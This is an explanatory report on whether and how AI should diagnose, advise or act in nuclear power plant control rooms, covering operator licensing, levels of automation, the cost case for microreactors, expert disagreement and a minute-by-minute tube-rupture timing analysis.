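# AI Decision-Making and Licensed Operators in Nuclear Plant Control

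## How a reactor is controlled and what its operators decide

A nuclear power plant makes electricity from the heat of fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei in a reactor core. The reactor's operators each hold a licence from a government regulator, and automatic systems can shut the reactor down without their help. Engineers have automated parts of the operators' job since the first commercial plants. The newer idea is to hand over some of the judgement too, by having artificial intelligence (AI) diagnose problems in the plant, advise the crew on how to respond, or operate the equipment itself.

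Most of the world's power reactors are pressurised water reactors. Pumps drive water through the core at a pressure high enough to keep it from boiling. The hot water then passes through thousands of thin tubes inside the steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water. The steam spins a turbine, condenses, and goes back to the steam generators as feedwater.

### The jobs of control and who does them

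Controlling a reactor means regulating its reactivity, removing heat from the fuel and confining radioactive material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, bases its design requirements on these three functions in *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (2016).

Reactivity measures how far the chain reaction is from a steady state. It equals (k − 1)/k, where k is the ratio of neutrons in one generation to those in the generation before. It is zero when power is steady, positive when power is rising, and negative when power is falling. Operators adjust it by moving control rods, which absorb neutrons, or by changing the amount of boron in the coolant. Heat must still be removed after the chain reaction stops, because radioactive products in the fuel keep giving off heat, about 6 per cent of full power in the first moments and around 1 per cent some hours later. Confinement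 depends mostly on physical barriers (the metal cladding round the fuel, the walls of the coolant system, and the containment building), and the crew mainly closes off paths through them.

Some of this work happens through physical processes alone. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), a literature review by staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives the example of the negative temperature coefficient in large water-cooled reactors, which slows the reaction as the core gets hotter. This prevents a runaway and gives the operators more time. Natural circulation can also carry heat away without pumps, but it can fail if a maintenance worker has left a valve closed.

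Layers of machinery and people handle the rest. Bye (2026) starts with the ordinary automatic controllers in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper from the Halden research project in Norway. Each controller keeps one quantity, such as the level in a tank, near a target. A common type measures the error e, the gap between target and measurement, and sets a valve using the formula K₁e + K₂∫e dt. The first term responds to the current error. The second builds up while an error persists, so even a small lasting error eventually moves the valve. Engineers choose K₁ and K₂ in advance.

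The reactor protection system, which is automatic and independent of these controllers, shuts the reactor down when a measurement crosses a set limit. It does this by rapidly inserting the control rods, which is called a scram. Several redundant channels measure each quantity, and the system scrams the reactor when the readings from enough of them, commonly two out of four, cross the limit. *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010) says that people should generally be in charge of automation, but it allows for automatic actions of this kind because people cannot perform some of them reliably in the time available.

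The crew forms the outermost layer, and some accidents require it to act. When a steam generator tube ruptures, radioactive water from the core side leaks into the steam side. The protection system will probably scram the reactor, and if it doesn't, an operator does so by hand. The crew then has to isolate the damaged steam generator by closing its main steam isolation valve and sending auxiliary feedwater to the others instead. The plant's safety analysis assumes the crew will do this in time, which makes it a credited operator action.

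### The crew and its procedures

*Human Factors for Advanced Reactors* (Boring, 2023) reports that control room staffing has hardly changed since commercial nuclear power began, with several licensed operators working together under a shift supervisor and field workers supporting them from elsewhere in the plant. In the United States, a licensed operator may work the controls, and a licensed senior operator may direct others who do. During an upset, one senior operator typically reads the procedure aloud and gives orders, which the operators at the panels carry out. The long-standing US minimum for a single running reactor is two senior operators and two operators.

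The crew can also call on a shift technical adviser, an engineer who stands back from the panels and independently judges what the plant is doing. The NRC created the post after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where the operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling water. At many plants, a senior operator with an engineering degree now also serves as the adviser.

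The established US route to an operator's licence takes a year and a half or more of classroom study, time in the plant and practice in a full-scale simulator. Candidates then take a written examination and an operating test, in which they work with a crew in the simulator and walk through individual tasks. The licence is for a particular plant. Its holder keeps training while it lasts, with an operating test every year and a written examination every two years.

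All this assumes a large reactor that people run mostly by hand. The NRC acknowledges in its guidance on staffing exemptions that its crew rules rest on that assumption and may not suit newer designs. NuScale, a small-reactor company, has approval for three operators to run up to twelve reactors from one room (Choi and Kim, 2026, *A Levels-of-Automation Framework for Computerized Procedure Systems in Small Modular Reactors*). Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, expect operators of such plants to take few manual actions during routine operation and to spend their time monitoring, diagnosing and handling exceptions.

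Written procedures limit what a crew has to decide. An alarm response procedure lists an alarm's likely causes, the automatic actions that should already have happened, and the first checks to make. Abnormal procedures cover upsets, such as the loss of a pump, during which the plant may be able to keep running. Crews use emergency procedures after a scram or after a safety system starts. After Three Mile Island, the industry rewrote the emergency procedures around symptoms, so that a crew can begin restoring cooling without first knowing what broke. In a common format, the left-hand column gives each action and its expected result, and the right-hand column gives the step to take if that result does not occur.

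That still leaves a good deal to the operators' judgement. They have to choose the right abnormal procedure, decide whether a condition holds when two instruments disagree, and recognise when to stop trying to keep the reactor running and scram it.

### A falling feedwater reading

Feedwater problems are common. *Operational Challenges to Feedwater/Steam Generator Water Level Control*, by Thomas, Whaley and Federico, ranks feedwater control and turbine control as the top contributors to unplanned outages.

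The water flows from the condenser through pumps and heaters to a regulating valve at each steam generator (Gibson, *Intro. to PWR Systems*, 1993). The valve's controller uses the water level, the steam flow out and the feedwater flow in. Level alone would be misleading because, when steam demand drops, bubbles in the boiling water collapse and the level falls for a while even though no water has been lost. The level-control instruments also send signals to the reactor protection system and the turbine trip (NRC, *Westinghouse Technology Manual*, 1998), so the reactor scrams if the level falls far enough.

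Suppose the feedwater reading for one steam generator drops while the plant is at full power. O'Hara and colleagues divide the work that follows into monitoring and detection, situation assessment, response planning and response implementation, or more simply, detection, diagnosis, choice and action.

Detecting the problem is the easy part in this case. An alarm sounds when steam flow and feedwater flow do not match, and an operator calls it out and looks at the trends.

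Diagnosis is harder, because a low flow reading may be false. If a pump has stopped or the valve has drifted shut, the water level will fall. But if the flow transmitter has failed low, the controller responds to the false reading by opening the valve wider, and the level rises. The operator therefore checks the reading against a second flow channel, the pump speed and the valve position before trusting it.

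The crew's response depends on the diagnosis. For a failed transmitter, the crew puts the controller in manual, steadies the level and switches to a healthy channel. For a lost pump, the senior operator opens the abnormal procedure and the crew cuts the turbine's output until the remaining pump can keep up. If the level is dropping too fast for that, the crew should scram the reactor by hand before the protection system does it. A needless scram loses production and puts a demand on the safety systems, so crews try to avoid one.

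The operator then repeats the order back, moves the control and watches for the expected response. Lower turbine output draws less heat from the coolant, so the coolant warms, and reactor power falls as the temperature coefficient and the control rods take effect. A decision about a water pump can therefore affect the reactivity of the core, and US law is strict about who may take actions that affect reactivity.

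AI could be used at any of these steps. At detection, it could filter the alarms, since one fault can set off dozens. At diagnosis, it could rank the possible causes. At choice, it could open the right procedure and recommend which branch to follow. At action, it could send the commands. Bye includes all of these and adds a path that bypasses the control room but that the crew can interrupt.

Bye points out that operators often recognise the state of the plant from the pattern of alarms. A filter that hides the wrong alarms would distort their diagnosis before they had received any advice they could question, even though filtering sounds like the mildest option.

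Plants already use AI outside this chain, mainly to monitor the condition of equipment and to search records of past events. Engineers have time to check the output in these uses. Bye cautions that once the same search tool is used to advise operators live, it belongs inside the control loop and needs the corresponding scrutiny.

### Fixed rules, learned models and language models

The feedwater controller and the reactor protection system are both an old kind of automation, following rules that people wrote and anyone can read. The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for fiscal years 2023 to 2027 uses the protection system as its example of automation, which follows prescriptive rules to do a specific task. The plan defines an autonomous system as one that learns when to act and what to do from an algorithm trained on data.

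Bye describes a case from the chemical industry, presented at an NRC conference in 2024, in which a controller built with machine learning took over a tank level that a conventional controller could not handle, and worked perfectly once trained. For a nuclear plant, Bye would want such a controller limited to a few inputs and outputs, so that engineers can test it for its intended use, and backed by conventional safety systems in case it fails. A trained model can to a certain extent give the same output for the same input, so engineers can test it much as they test other software. This repeatability helps, but the model can still give the same wrong output each time the plant enters a condition unlike its training data.

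Large language models, which generate text using patterns learned from vast amounts of writing, are a harder case because they can produce fluent but false statements. Bye contrasts the 94 per cent accuracy that might satisfy an AI engineer with the failure rates of around one in a million that nuclear process control requires. The comparison is rough, because a share of correct answers differs from a safety device's failure rate, and an adviser whose every suggestion an operator checks need not meet the standard for a scram circuit. It still explains why Bye would base any safety claim on the conventional systems around the AI.

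### How much to delegate

A system's authority can't be inferred from the kind of technology it uses. The reactor protection system follows simple fixed rules, yet it scrams the reactor without operator approval, while the most capable language model might only display text on a screen. The table therefore uses a separate scale for authority and applies it to the loss of a feedwater pump.

| Degree of delegation | What happens when the pump stops | NRC's AI levels (2023) | O'Hara and colleagues' levels (2010) |
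|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Software groups the alarms and plots the trends | 1 or 2 | 1, manual, or 2, shared |
| Advice | Software recommends cutting turbine output; an operator decides and does it | 2 | 2, shared |
| Human in the loop | Software prepares the cut and makes it once an operator approves | Between 2 and 3 | 3, by consent |
| Human on the loop | Software makes the cut while an operator watches and can stop it | 3 | 4, by exception |
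| Autonomous operation | Software handles the whole upset without relying on the crew | 4 | 5, autonomous |

The NRC names its levels insight (1), collaboration (2), operation (3) and fully autonomous (4), with 0 for no AI. These levels correspond only loosely to those in the other columns, and the mismatches are important.

Level 1 covers only uses that would not affect plant safety, security or control. The same diagnostic screen could therefore be Level 1 in a planning office and Level 2 in front of an operator. At Level 2, a human vets the recommendation and carries it out, while at Level 3 the algorithm decides and acts under human oversight. A system that acts only after an operator presses "approve" fits neither description. Choi and Kim place the tipping point of their own six-level scale at this kind of system, because the operator now approves actions rather than controlling the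 plant. The reactor protection system, although independent, is Level 0 because it contains no AI.

Definitions of the higher levels of automation also differ. O'Hara and colleagues use "exception" for automation that proceeds until it meets specified circumstances, in which operators must approve the critical decisions. Choi and Kim use the word for a system that announces an action and carries it out unless the operator objects within a set time. At O'Hara and colleagues' autonomous level, operators still monitor the system and are ready to step in, while the NRC's Level 4 relies on neither intervention nor oversight.

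The NRC calls its levels "notional", not a rule, but warns in its plan that higher levels may bring closer regulatory scrutiny. The agency's next plan, Flanders's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, covers the NRC's own use of AI and has no such levels. Since a September 2026 executive order, the agency has been replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence (SI)" in its communications. Both terms refer to the same technologies, according to the NRC's *Super Intelligence* page (2026).

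The level of automation can also change within one system. O'Hara and colleagues describe a computerised procedure that normally runs a block of steps and then stops for the operator, but the crew can switch it to step-by-step control. Choi and Kim would automate more in normal running, where long periods of monitoring wear down attention, and less in emergency procedures, where they want operators to keep authority.

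The NRC staff's review of 123 works on dividing tasks between people and machines found overwhelming support for the middle of the scale, where a person approves each action or can intervene within a set time. The works come from many industries, and the largest group, about two in five, offers qualitative frameworks without performance measurements. A designer can reasonably start from their agreement, but it is weak evidence of how a particular crew would perform with a particular AI.

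## The case for letting AI decide, and the case against

### What plants use in 2026

Most AI in American nuclear plants is used for paperwork. In August 2026 the start-up Atomic Canyon and three industry organisations announced "fleetwide availability" of the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, or NIVA, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). Any commercial plant that belongs to the organisations can use it, though some may not have adopted it. NIVA searches a plant's enormous collection of documents and answers questions about them. Each answer cites the records behind it so that staff can check it, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Constellation Energy, which has the country's largest nuclear fleet, already uses NIVA.

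Atomic Canyon had earlier worked with the Diablo Canyon plant in California. The American Nuclear Society's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025) reports that the company's software sorts through millions of documents for licensing work, and that the plant also expected AI to help schedule maintenance.

AI is also commonly used to sort defect reports. Plants log every problem, from a broken office chair to a leaking pipe, and experienced staff spend tens of hours working out which ones matter. Idaho National Laboratory, the US government's main nuclear research centre, built a tool called MIRACLE that reads these reports and ranks them by importance, as described in Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*.

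None of these tools can move a valve or a control rod. Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, says machines should not make operational decisions, and Axios reports that Lauderdale thinks AI should help plant workers, not replace them. Atomic Canyon is a document-search company, so it gives up little by taking this position, but the position does match what plants use its product for.

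Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, wants its fault-diagnosis software, PRO-AID, to help operators run the plant. Slashdot's *Can AI Help Manage Nuclear Reactors?*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal article, reported in April 2025 that no commercial plant had yet adopted PRO-AID.

### Why delegate more

Supporters of a larger role for AI expect it to respond sooner. Software can compare every reading with a digital twin, a computer model updated with live data from the plant, and detect a drift before any reading reaches an alarm limit. Rian Bahran, the US Energy Department's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear reactors, has described systems that would catch small deviations early and recommend action in advance, according to 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms*. In the feedwater example, such a system might alert the crew to a failing pump while it was still running.

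Supporters also expect fewer mistakes. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* lists less human error among the benefits of AI in nuclear energy, though it gives no error rates for people or software. Ahmad Al Rashdan, who leads the work on MIRACLE, told Reuters Events that the tool had outperformed people in every test. But those tests involved sorting reports, where someone can correct a mistake the next morning, while a crew that isolates the wrong steam generator has much less time to recover.

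Another argument for automation is the cost of labour. Al Rashdan argues that nuclear power's reliance on people has made it expensive compared with industries that automated. The Argonne engineer in the PRO-AID story, quoted by Slashdot, said that if a machine handles simpler tasks, "when someone retires, you don't need to replace him or her". The engineer also expects utilities to bring the monitoring staff of several plants together in one place, as owners of gas plants already do.

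The argument is strongest for microreactors, which produce a few megawatts, or tens at most. Developers want to put them at mines and in isolated communities, where a resident crew would be hard to recruit and house. Slides from Idaho National Laboratory propose replacing many small control rooms with one remote centre. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission report on microreactor staffing notes that in some designs operators work off site or supervise several reactors at once.

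### What a crew costs per megawatt-hour

A rough calculation shows how much the size of the reactor matters. The cost of the control room crew per megawatt-hour is

c = (n × s × w) / E

where n is the number of posts the plant fills round the clock, s is the number of employees it takes to fill one post, w is the yearly cost of each employee, and E is the electricity generated in a year. A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works about 1,750 of them, so s is about 5. Let w be $200,000, an assumed round figure for pay, benefits and training.

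The large plant in this comparison is an average US reactor, which generated about 8.35 million megawatt-hours in 2025. The Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), the industry's trade association, counts 94 US reactors with a combined output of 784.8 million megawatt-hours that year. The small plant is assumed to be a 5-megawatt microreactor with the same capacity factor as the fleet, 92.7 per cent, so it would generate about 40,600 megawatt-hours a year.

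| Arrangement | Crew cost per reactor per year | Crew cost per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Large reactor, four licensed posts | $4 million | $0.48 |
| Microreactor, the same four posts | $4 million | $99 |
| Microreactor, one resident operator | $1 million | $25 |
| Microreactor, one remote operator for ten reactors | $0.1 million | $2.50 |

The average US plant spent $31.76 per megawatt-hour on capital, fuel and operations in 2023, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Costs in Context* (2025), and the four posts account for about 1.5 per cent of that. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) projects around $120 per megawatt-hour for a mass-produced microreactor, and four posts would cost about four-fifths of that. The projection is for a particular design and the $200,000 is a guess, but the posts would cost about two hundred times as much per megawatt-hour at the microreactor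 as at the average plant, and no plausible wage would close that gap.

Replacing licensed operators would save a large plant very little, about 50 cents per megawatt-hour if all four posts were removed. Any large saving has to come from the maintenance, engineering, security and administrative staff, whom the calculation leaves out. At a microreactor, however, the cost of a conventional crew could bankrupt the business.

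Even for microreactors, the saving comes from having fewer people per reactor, and AI is only one way to achieve that. With ordinary automation, a reactor that stays safe without operator action might share a remote operator with nine others, if the new US licensing rules allow it. A cost model from Idaho National Laboratory (2026) treats whether the reactor runs autonomously, the number of operators and the number of reactors each one monitors as separate inputs. Responding to upsets also takes up very little of a microreactor's staff time over a year. Most of the saving would come from automating routine monitoring and upkeep, so the economic case for AI is weakest for emergency decisions, which people are most reluctant to hand over.

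### The Genesis Mission and the 5 per cent figure

The US government has adopted much of the case for delegation. Its Genesis Mission, launched by presidential order in November 2025, aims to speed up American science and engineering with AI. For nuclear energy, the Department of Energy sets goals of "at least 2x schedule acceleration" and "greater than 50% operational cost reductions". It plans to use AI at every stage of a reactor's life, from design to daily operation, in what it calls "human-in-the-loop" workflows.

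The schedule here is the time it takes to get a reactor built and running, not the time it takes to respond to an alarm. *Overview of NE Focus Areas in DOE's Genesis AI Initiative* (Vilim, 2026) reports an early result of the same kind, in which a plant workflow that took two weeks by hand now takes about 24 hours. That helps engineers, but it is little evidence about the control room.

The programme's documents vary in how much of plant operation they would delegate to AI. The Department of Energy's March 2026 call for applications has a category for "autonomous power plant operations", aimed mainly at small reactors and microreactors, but it mostly covers advice from digital twins that detect anomalies and recommend actions. It also requires human oversight suited to high-consequence systems. Argonne National Laboratory goes further in its account of Prometheus, the main nuclear project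 under the Genesis Mission. Software agents would manage routine plant tasks and alert an operator when a complex decision came up, and the project aims to halve the need for operating staff.

Letting agents run routine tasks until they meet something difficult is closer to what O'Hara and colleagues call automation by exception than to keeping a human in the loop. Officials have described the Prometheus reactor project in both ways. In January 2026, the director of Idaho National Laboratory told Congress that AI would operate the reactor "with minimal human intervention", according to POWER. In July, the laboratory announced a $60 million award to the project and described its workflows as "human-in-the-loop" (*Genesis Mission funds AI innovation to speed up safe, affordable nuclear energy*, 2026). Both descriptions can be accurate only if the reactor seldom does anything that needs approval.

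The most quoted figure in this debate is an estimate of less than 5 per cent "human intervention during normal operations". According to 404 Media, the estimate and the quoted wording come from a slide that Bahran showed at an IAEA symposium on AI and nuclear energy in Vienna on 3 December 2025. The figure is an aspiration for future plants, and nobody has measured it at an existing one.

The wording leaves out accidents and upsets, and it doesn't specify what the percentage measures. If it counts control movements, today's plants may already meet it, because automatic controllers adjust valves all day while the operators watch. If it counts hours of attention, operators would be needed for about 72 minutes a day, and the control room could stand empty the rest of the time. Bahran promised "humans in the loop" in the talk, but only when discussing reactor design. The remarks on running plants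 described AI that interprets data and recommends actions, a more modest role than the slide suggests.

### Advice without authority

Many people who work on AI for nuclear plants want it only to advise. Xingang Zhao, a nuclear engineer at the University of Tennessee, thinks AI should produce results that help operators and other experts decide, not make the decisions itself. He does not want people to see it as "a replacement for humans", according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear is being deployed to support AI*. The American Nuclear Society reports that Zhao also predicts the industry will not let AI "take control" of reactors, and that he cites safety and security risks as one reason to keep people running them.

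In a Reuters Events interview that predates the Genesis Mission, Craig Primer, who directs plant modernisation research at Idaho National Laboratory, compared AI in nuclear plants to safety systems in cars. Primer said plants use AI like a forward-collision warning, which alerts the driver, but it could one day act more like the brakes. Primer wanted the industry to identify the decisions with serious consequences and keep a human in the loop for those, and did not expect AI in safety-related functions for the foreseeable future. Primer's limit therefore depends on a decision's consequences, while Zhao's applies to control in general. A microreactor developer could accept Primer's limit because it would let software handle routine adjustments.

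Others in this camp care most about who is responsible for the result. *Past Present and Future Applications of AI in the Nuclear Sector* (2025), from VCDNP, a Vienna research centre on disarmament, accepts that AI may enhance tasks but insists that people keep ultimate responsibility for what the machines do. Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA and is enthusiastic about AI in the industry, said that AI still needs a human to make sure it is right, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA hosts first AI nuclear symposium*.

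Supporters of delegation respond with an economic argument. An AI that only advises still needs an operator to act on its advice, and one resident operator adds about $25 per megawatt-hour to the cost of power from the microreactor in the table. A remote operator could cover ten reactors at a tenth of the cost per reactor, but would have to divide their attention if several had trouble at once, as might happen in a regional storm.

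### The objection from Khlaaf and Guerra

Heidy Khlaaf is the head AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry's power. Khlaaf told 404 Media that the 5 per cent aspiration, together with AI-generated safety analysis and licensing, shows "a concerted effort to move away from humans in the loop". Khlaaf said that other safety-critical fields typically emphasise "meaningful human control", and that this programme would be unheard of in them. On this view, occasional intervention in a plant that otherwise runs itself does not amount to control.

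Sofia Guerra, a nuclear safety specialist who has worked with the IAEA and the NRC, was in the audience in Vienna. She has more practical worries. Small mistakes by an AI system could cascade into a serious accident, and people could lose the "know-how and safety culture to act as required". The second worry bears on the 5 per cent figure because, under the arrangement on the slide, people are kept for abnormal conditions, yet a crew that hardly touches the plant in normal operation gets little practice at taking over.

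Guerra and Khlaaf have also written a report together for AI Now. It deals mainly with language models that draft licensing documents, so it is not direct evidence about control rooms, but one of its arguments applies there too. They write that the licensing process is meant to make people reason about a plant and understand why it is safe, and a faster draft does not supply that understanding. Likewise, a control room crew needs to understand the plant as well as have the right instruction. They also warn of a conflict of interest, because AI companies are investing in the nuclear suppliers they want to power their data centres.

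The programme has an answer to the charge, although its documents don't name the two critics. On its *Prometheus* page, Idaho National Laboratory promises that AI will monitor operations, detect anomalies and recommend actions "while maintaining human oversight". The laboratory also promises to measure each claimed advantage against a baseline recorded beforehand, and to publish the data so that others can reproduce the results. Publishing the data would help answer the complaint about unsupported claims, but the promise of oversight does less to answer Khlaaf, who complains that the word can describe a person who rarely intervenes.

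Chris Ritter, who runs Idaho National Laboratory's AI division, offers a better answer to Guerra's fear of cascading mistakes. He told the laboratory's news service that in an experiment that adjusted a university research reactor remotely, "the reactor's own safety controls always have the final say". If such protection works independently of the AI, a bad command should end in a scram and some lost output. This does not resolve the concern about know-how, because the crew still has work to do after some scrams, as with the ruptured steam generator tube.

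### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about responsibility, and no experiment will settle it. VCDNP would presumably want a person to answer for the machine even if the machine never erred. Much of the rest depends on things people can measure. Supporters of delegation assume that earlier detection and faster action would change how an upset ends, which is true only if crews now run short of time. They also assume that AI makes fewer mistakes than a trained crew, including in conditions its training data did not cover. Zhao's position depends on operators catching bad advice despite automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Guerra expects operators' skills to fade as they do less, and Ritter's answer holds only if the protection system can stop every dangerous command an AI might send. To make the economic case, someone also has to show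 how much of the saving at a small reactor comes from AI rather than from a simpler reactor and a shared control room.

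## Speed and the time a decision has

A faster decision makes a plant safer only if a slower one would have come too late. A runaway chain reaction would leave a fraction of a second to decide, a ruptured steam generator tube leaves tens of minutes, and a slowly wearing pump may leave weeks.

### Why people can control a chain reaction

Fission releases most of its neutrons at once, and these prompt neutrons cause the next fissions within about a ten-thousandth of a second. A small share, about 0.65 per cent in uranium fuel, comes later from the radioactive decay of fission products. These delayed neutrons take about 12.5 seconds on average, according to *Prompt And Delayed Neutrons Summary*, a text for training plant staff. The average time for all neutrons is about 0.0065 × 12.5, or 0.08 seconds, hundreds of times longer than for prompt neutrons alone.

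Engineers describe how fast power changes by the reactor period T, the time power takes to grow by a factor of e, about 2.72. A companion text, *Reactor Period*, gives the period as a prompt term plus a delayed term. For a constant reactivity ρ that is positive but smaller than the delayed fraction β, this comes to

T = ℓ/ρ + (β − ρ)/(λρ)

where ℓ is the lifetime of a prompt neutron and λ is the average decay constant of the fission products that emit delayed neutrons.

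Suppose an operator withdraws the control rods far enough to add a reactivity of 0.001. With β = 0.0065, λ = 0.08 per second and ℓ = 0.0001 seconds,

T = 0.0001/0.001 + 0.0055/(0.08 × 0.001) = 0.1 + 68.75 ≈ 69 seconds

Without delayed neutrons, the reactor period would be 0.1 seconds, and power would grow about 22,000-fold in one second. With them, power jumps by about 18 per cent almost immediately and then climbs by about 1.5 per cent a second. An operator has time to notice the rise and drive the control rods back in. In a reactor already at power, the heating of the fuel and water slows the rise further.

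This protection disappears if the reactivity reaches β, because prompt neutrons can then sustain the reaction by themselves. In an example from IAEA training material, a reactivity of 0.012 would make power grow more than sevenfold in a hundredth of a second. Some research reactors deliberately exceed β in short pulses, using fuel that stops the reaction as it heats up. No crew or AI could decide anything in that time, so designers of power reactors have to prevent reactivity from reaching β.

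### Decisions that take seconds

The reactor protection system already handles the fastest events that a plant must survive. Idaho National Laboratory describes how this works in Westinghouse plants: a trip signal opens the circuit breakers that supply power to the rod drives, and the rods drop into the core. Safety analyses for plants of this type typically allow between half a second and two seconds from when a reading crosses its limit to when the rods are released. Trips that depend on temperature sensors take several seconds. The rods then take another two or three seconds to fall.

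A more capable computer could save very little of this time, since most of it is taken up by the sensors, the breakers and the rods' fall under gravity. An AI that inserted the rods through the ordinary controls would be far slower. In the US-APWR, a large Mitsubishi design, the rods move at about 48 steps a minute under manual control, according to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission training manual. Full insertion takes more than 200 steps, or over four minutes.

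The same manual describes an analogue backup in case one software fault disables both the protection system and the ordinary controls. The backup automates the critical actions needed in the first 10 minutes, and the designers count on operators only after that. AI therefore has little to offer in the first few seconds, and any safety benefit from its speed has to come in the minutes and hours that follow.

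### Time available and time required

An engineer who wants the safety analysis to rely on a credited operator action has to show that the crew will have time for it. The NRC (2016) explains how in the human factors chapter of its *Standard Review Plan*, the manual its staff use to judge applications. The test compares two times:

margin = time available − time required

Analysts determine the time available by working out how long the plant would take to reach a limit if nobody acted. The time required is how long people take to detect and diagnose the problem, choose a response and carry it out, including the time they spend talking to each other and walking to equipment.

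The margin has to allow for uncertainty in both figures. The NRC will accept a margin equal to the time needed for the slowest recovery from any single credible operator error. If the margin is under 30 minutes, NRC staff review the case more closely and expect at least two methods of checking the estimate. Licensed crews then perform the action in a full-scale simulator. Their average time must not exceed the estimate, and each crew's time plus the margin must not exceed the time available. If crews cannot meet these limits, the NRC tells designers to consider automation.

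The industry's own standard for such actions is the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), which the society reaffirmed in 2024. The 1984 edition gave designers simple timing rules for deciding whether an operator could start a safety system or it had to start automatically, according to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*. The NRC cautions that the time intervals in the 1994 edition came from tests with analogue controls and may not hold for newer control rooms. An AI adviser would change the crew's work again, so a vendor claiming it saves time would need new timings from real crews.

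### A tube rupture, minute by minute

Safety analyses used to assume that a crew could stop the leak from a ruptured steam generator tube within 30 minutes. When tubes ruptured at the Ginna and Prairie Island plants, the crews took significantly longer. The NRC then asked utilities to justify their assumptions. *Design Basis Analysis of a Postulated Steam Generator Tube Rupture Event* (Boatwright, Maier and To, 1988) provides that justification for the Comanche Peak plant in Texas.

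The crew has limited time to stop the damaged steam generator from overfilling. If it overfills, water enters the steam lines and may break them, or it may jam open a safety valve built for steam, which would release radioactive material directly into the air.

The utility timed licensed crews in its simulator in August and September 1987. Each crew was half the normal size, the minimum for the control room. The exercise disabled the radiation monitors and the automatic scrams, and cut off outside power when the crew scrammed the reactor by hand. In the nine usable runs, crews took between 4.2 and 12.84 minutes to isolate the damaged generator, averaging 9.8. They then took another 1.8 to 4.8 minutes to start cooling the reactor.

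For the safety analysis, Boatwright and colleagues rounded the slowest isolation time up to 13 minutes. They also assumed that a feedwater valve stuck open, which delayed the crew by two more minutes.

| Stage | Minutes | What takes the time | Could AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the damaged generator's steam line | 13 | Detection, diagnosis and first actions | Yes, in part |
| Stopping its feedwater | 2 | Noticing the stuck valve and closing another | Yes, in part |
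| Starting to cool the reactor | 5 | Checking and preparing equipment | Yes, in part |
| Cooling the reactor | 11.3 | Releasing steam from the healthy generators | No |
| Starting to lower the pressure | 2 | Procedure steps | Slightly |
| Lowering the pressure | 3.3 | Flow through a relief valve | No |
| Stopping the emergency cooling pumps | 1 | Procedure steps | Slightly |
| Total | 37.6 | | |

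About 14.6 of these minutes are physical cooling and depressurising, which no decision-maker can hurry. The crew accounts for the other 23.

At the end, 320 of the damaged generator's 5,954 cubic feet were still free of water. Before the crew stopped it, auxiliary feedwater was entering at roughly 614 gallons (82 cubic feet) a minute, which would have filled the remaining space in about four minutes. Delay matters much less after the emergency pumps stop, because the leak settles at about 7 pounds of water a second and would take over half an hour to fill the same space.

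### Where AI could save time

In the same exercise, the fastest crew isolated the leaking generator more than eight minutes before the slowest. That gap is the best argument for AI in this accident. The early signs are scattered across the panels: falling reactor coolant pressure, a mismatch between steam and feedwater flow, and small changes in the generators' water levels. After a scram, the crew must first confirm that the rods are in and the safety systems are running. Software could compare the four generators during those checks and show the crew which one is leaking.

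Software would still have to wait for the evidence to appear. With the radiation monitors disabled, the main clue was the rising water level in the damaged generator, and that rise becomes marked only after the scram. Working monitors would reveal the leak sooner, but Boatwright and colleagues gave them no credit because the monitors are not safety-grade. An AI that relied on them might work well in daily use but still receive no credit in the safety analysis.

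AI could also save time when one fault sets off dozens of alarms, or when a crew runs several reactors and must work out which one needs attention first. The case for AI is weaker for frequent changes in power, because the US-APWR's ordinary controllers can already follow changes in demand of 5 per cent of full power a minute. AI might help plan a day's rod and boron movements, subject to the legal limits on load following, but this would save staff effort without making the plant respond faster.

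Many delays come from physical constraints rather than the time people take to think. At the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee, chemists expected to need 15 to 30 minutes to take and analyse a water sample that could identify the damaged steam generator, according to TVA's *Steam Generator Tube Rupture* (1993). Workers there close some of the backup valves by hand. At Comanche Peak, staff said they would not send anyone to close a stuck relief valve's manual backup, because escaping steam could make the area dangerous, so the valve would stay open even if an AI diagnosed the fault instantly.

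Faster decisions would help even less at some newer reactors. In Westinghouse's AP1000, a passive heat exchanger cools the reactor after many upsets, and for those events the *AP1000 Design Control Document* requires no operator action to keep the plant safe. The NRC's *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Human-System Considerations for Advanced Reactors* (2021) notes that microreactors may need few or no credited operator actions. The safety case for faster decisions is weakest at microreactors, where AI makes the most economic sense.

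### What checking and approval cost

An AI's answer does not close a valve by itself. With a human in the loop, the time from the start of the event to the finished action is

t = evidence + computation + checking + approval + execution

Assumed figures for the tube rupture show how these add up. One crew isolated the generator in 4.2 minutes, so there must be enough evidence to act by about then. Suppose the AI has its evidence at minute 4, and computation and an automatic check against the plant's physics take half a minute. An operator then spends two minutes confirming the answer on separate instruments, the senior operator takes one minute to decide and give the order, and closing the valves takes another half minute, so the crew isolates the generator at minute 8.

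That would save the slowest crew almost five minutes and the average crew less than two. The fastest crew would lose almost four minutes if it waited for the AI. In the safety analysis, isolation at minute 8 instead of minute 13 would keep out about 400 cubic feet of auxiliary feedwater, which more than doubles the spare room in the generator. On these assumptions, speed improves safety even with human approval, mostly by helping slow crews.

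Confirmation and approval take three of the eight minutes. A designer could recover them by letting the AI act while the crew watches, but the crew would then have to catch a wrong action after it had started. A designer could also shorten the confirmation by showing the operator exactly which readings support the diagnosis. An operator who approves without looking at those readings saves time but has not checked the diagnosis.

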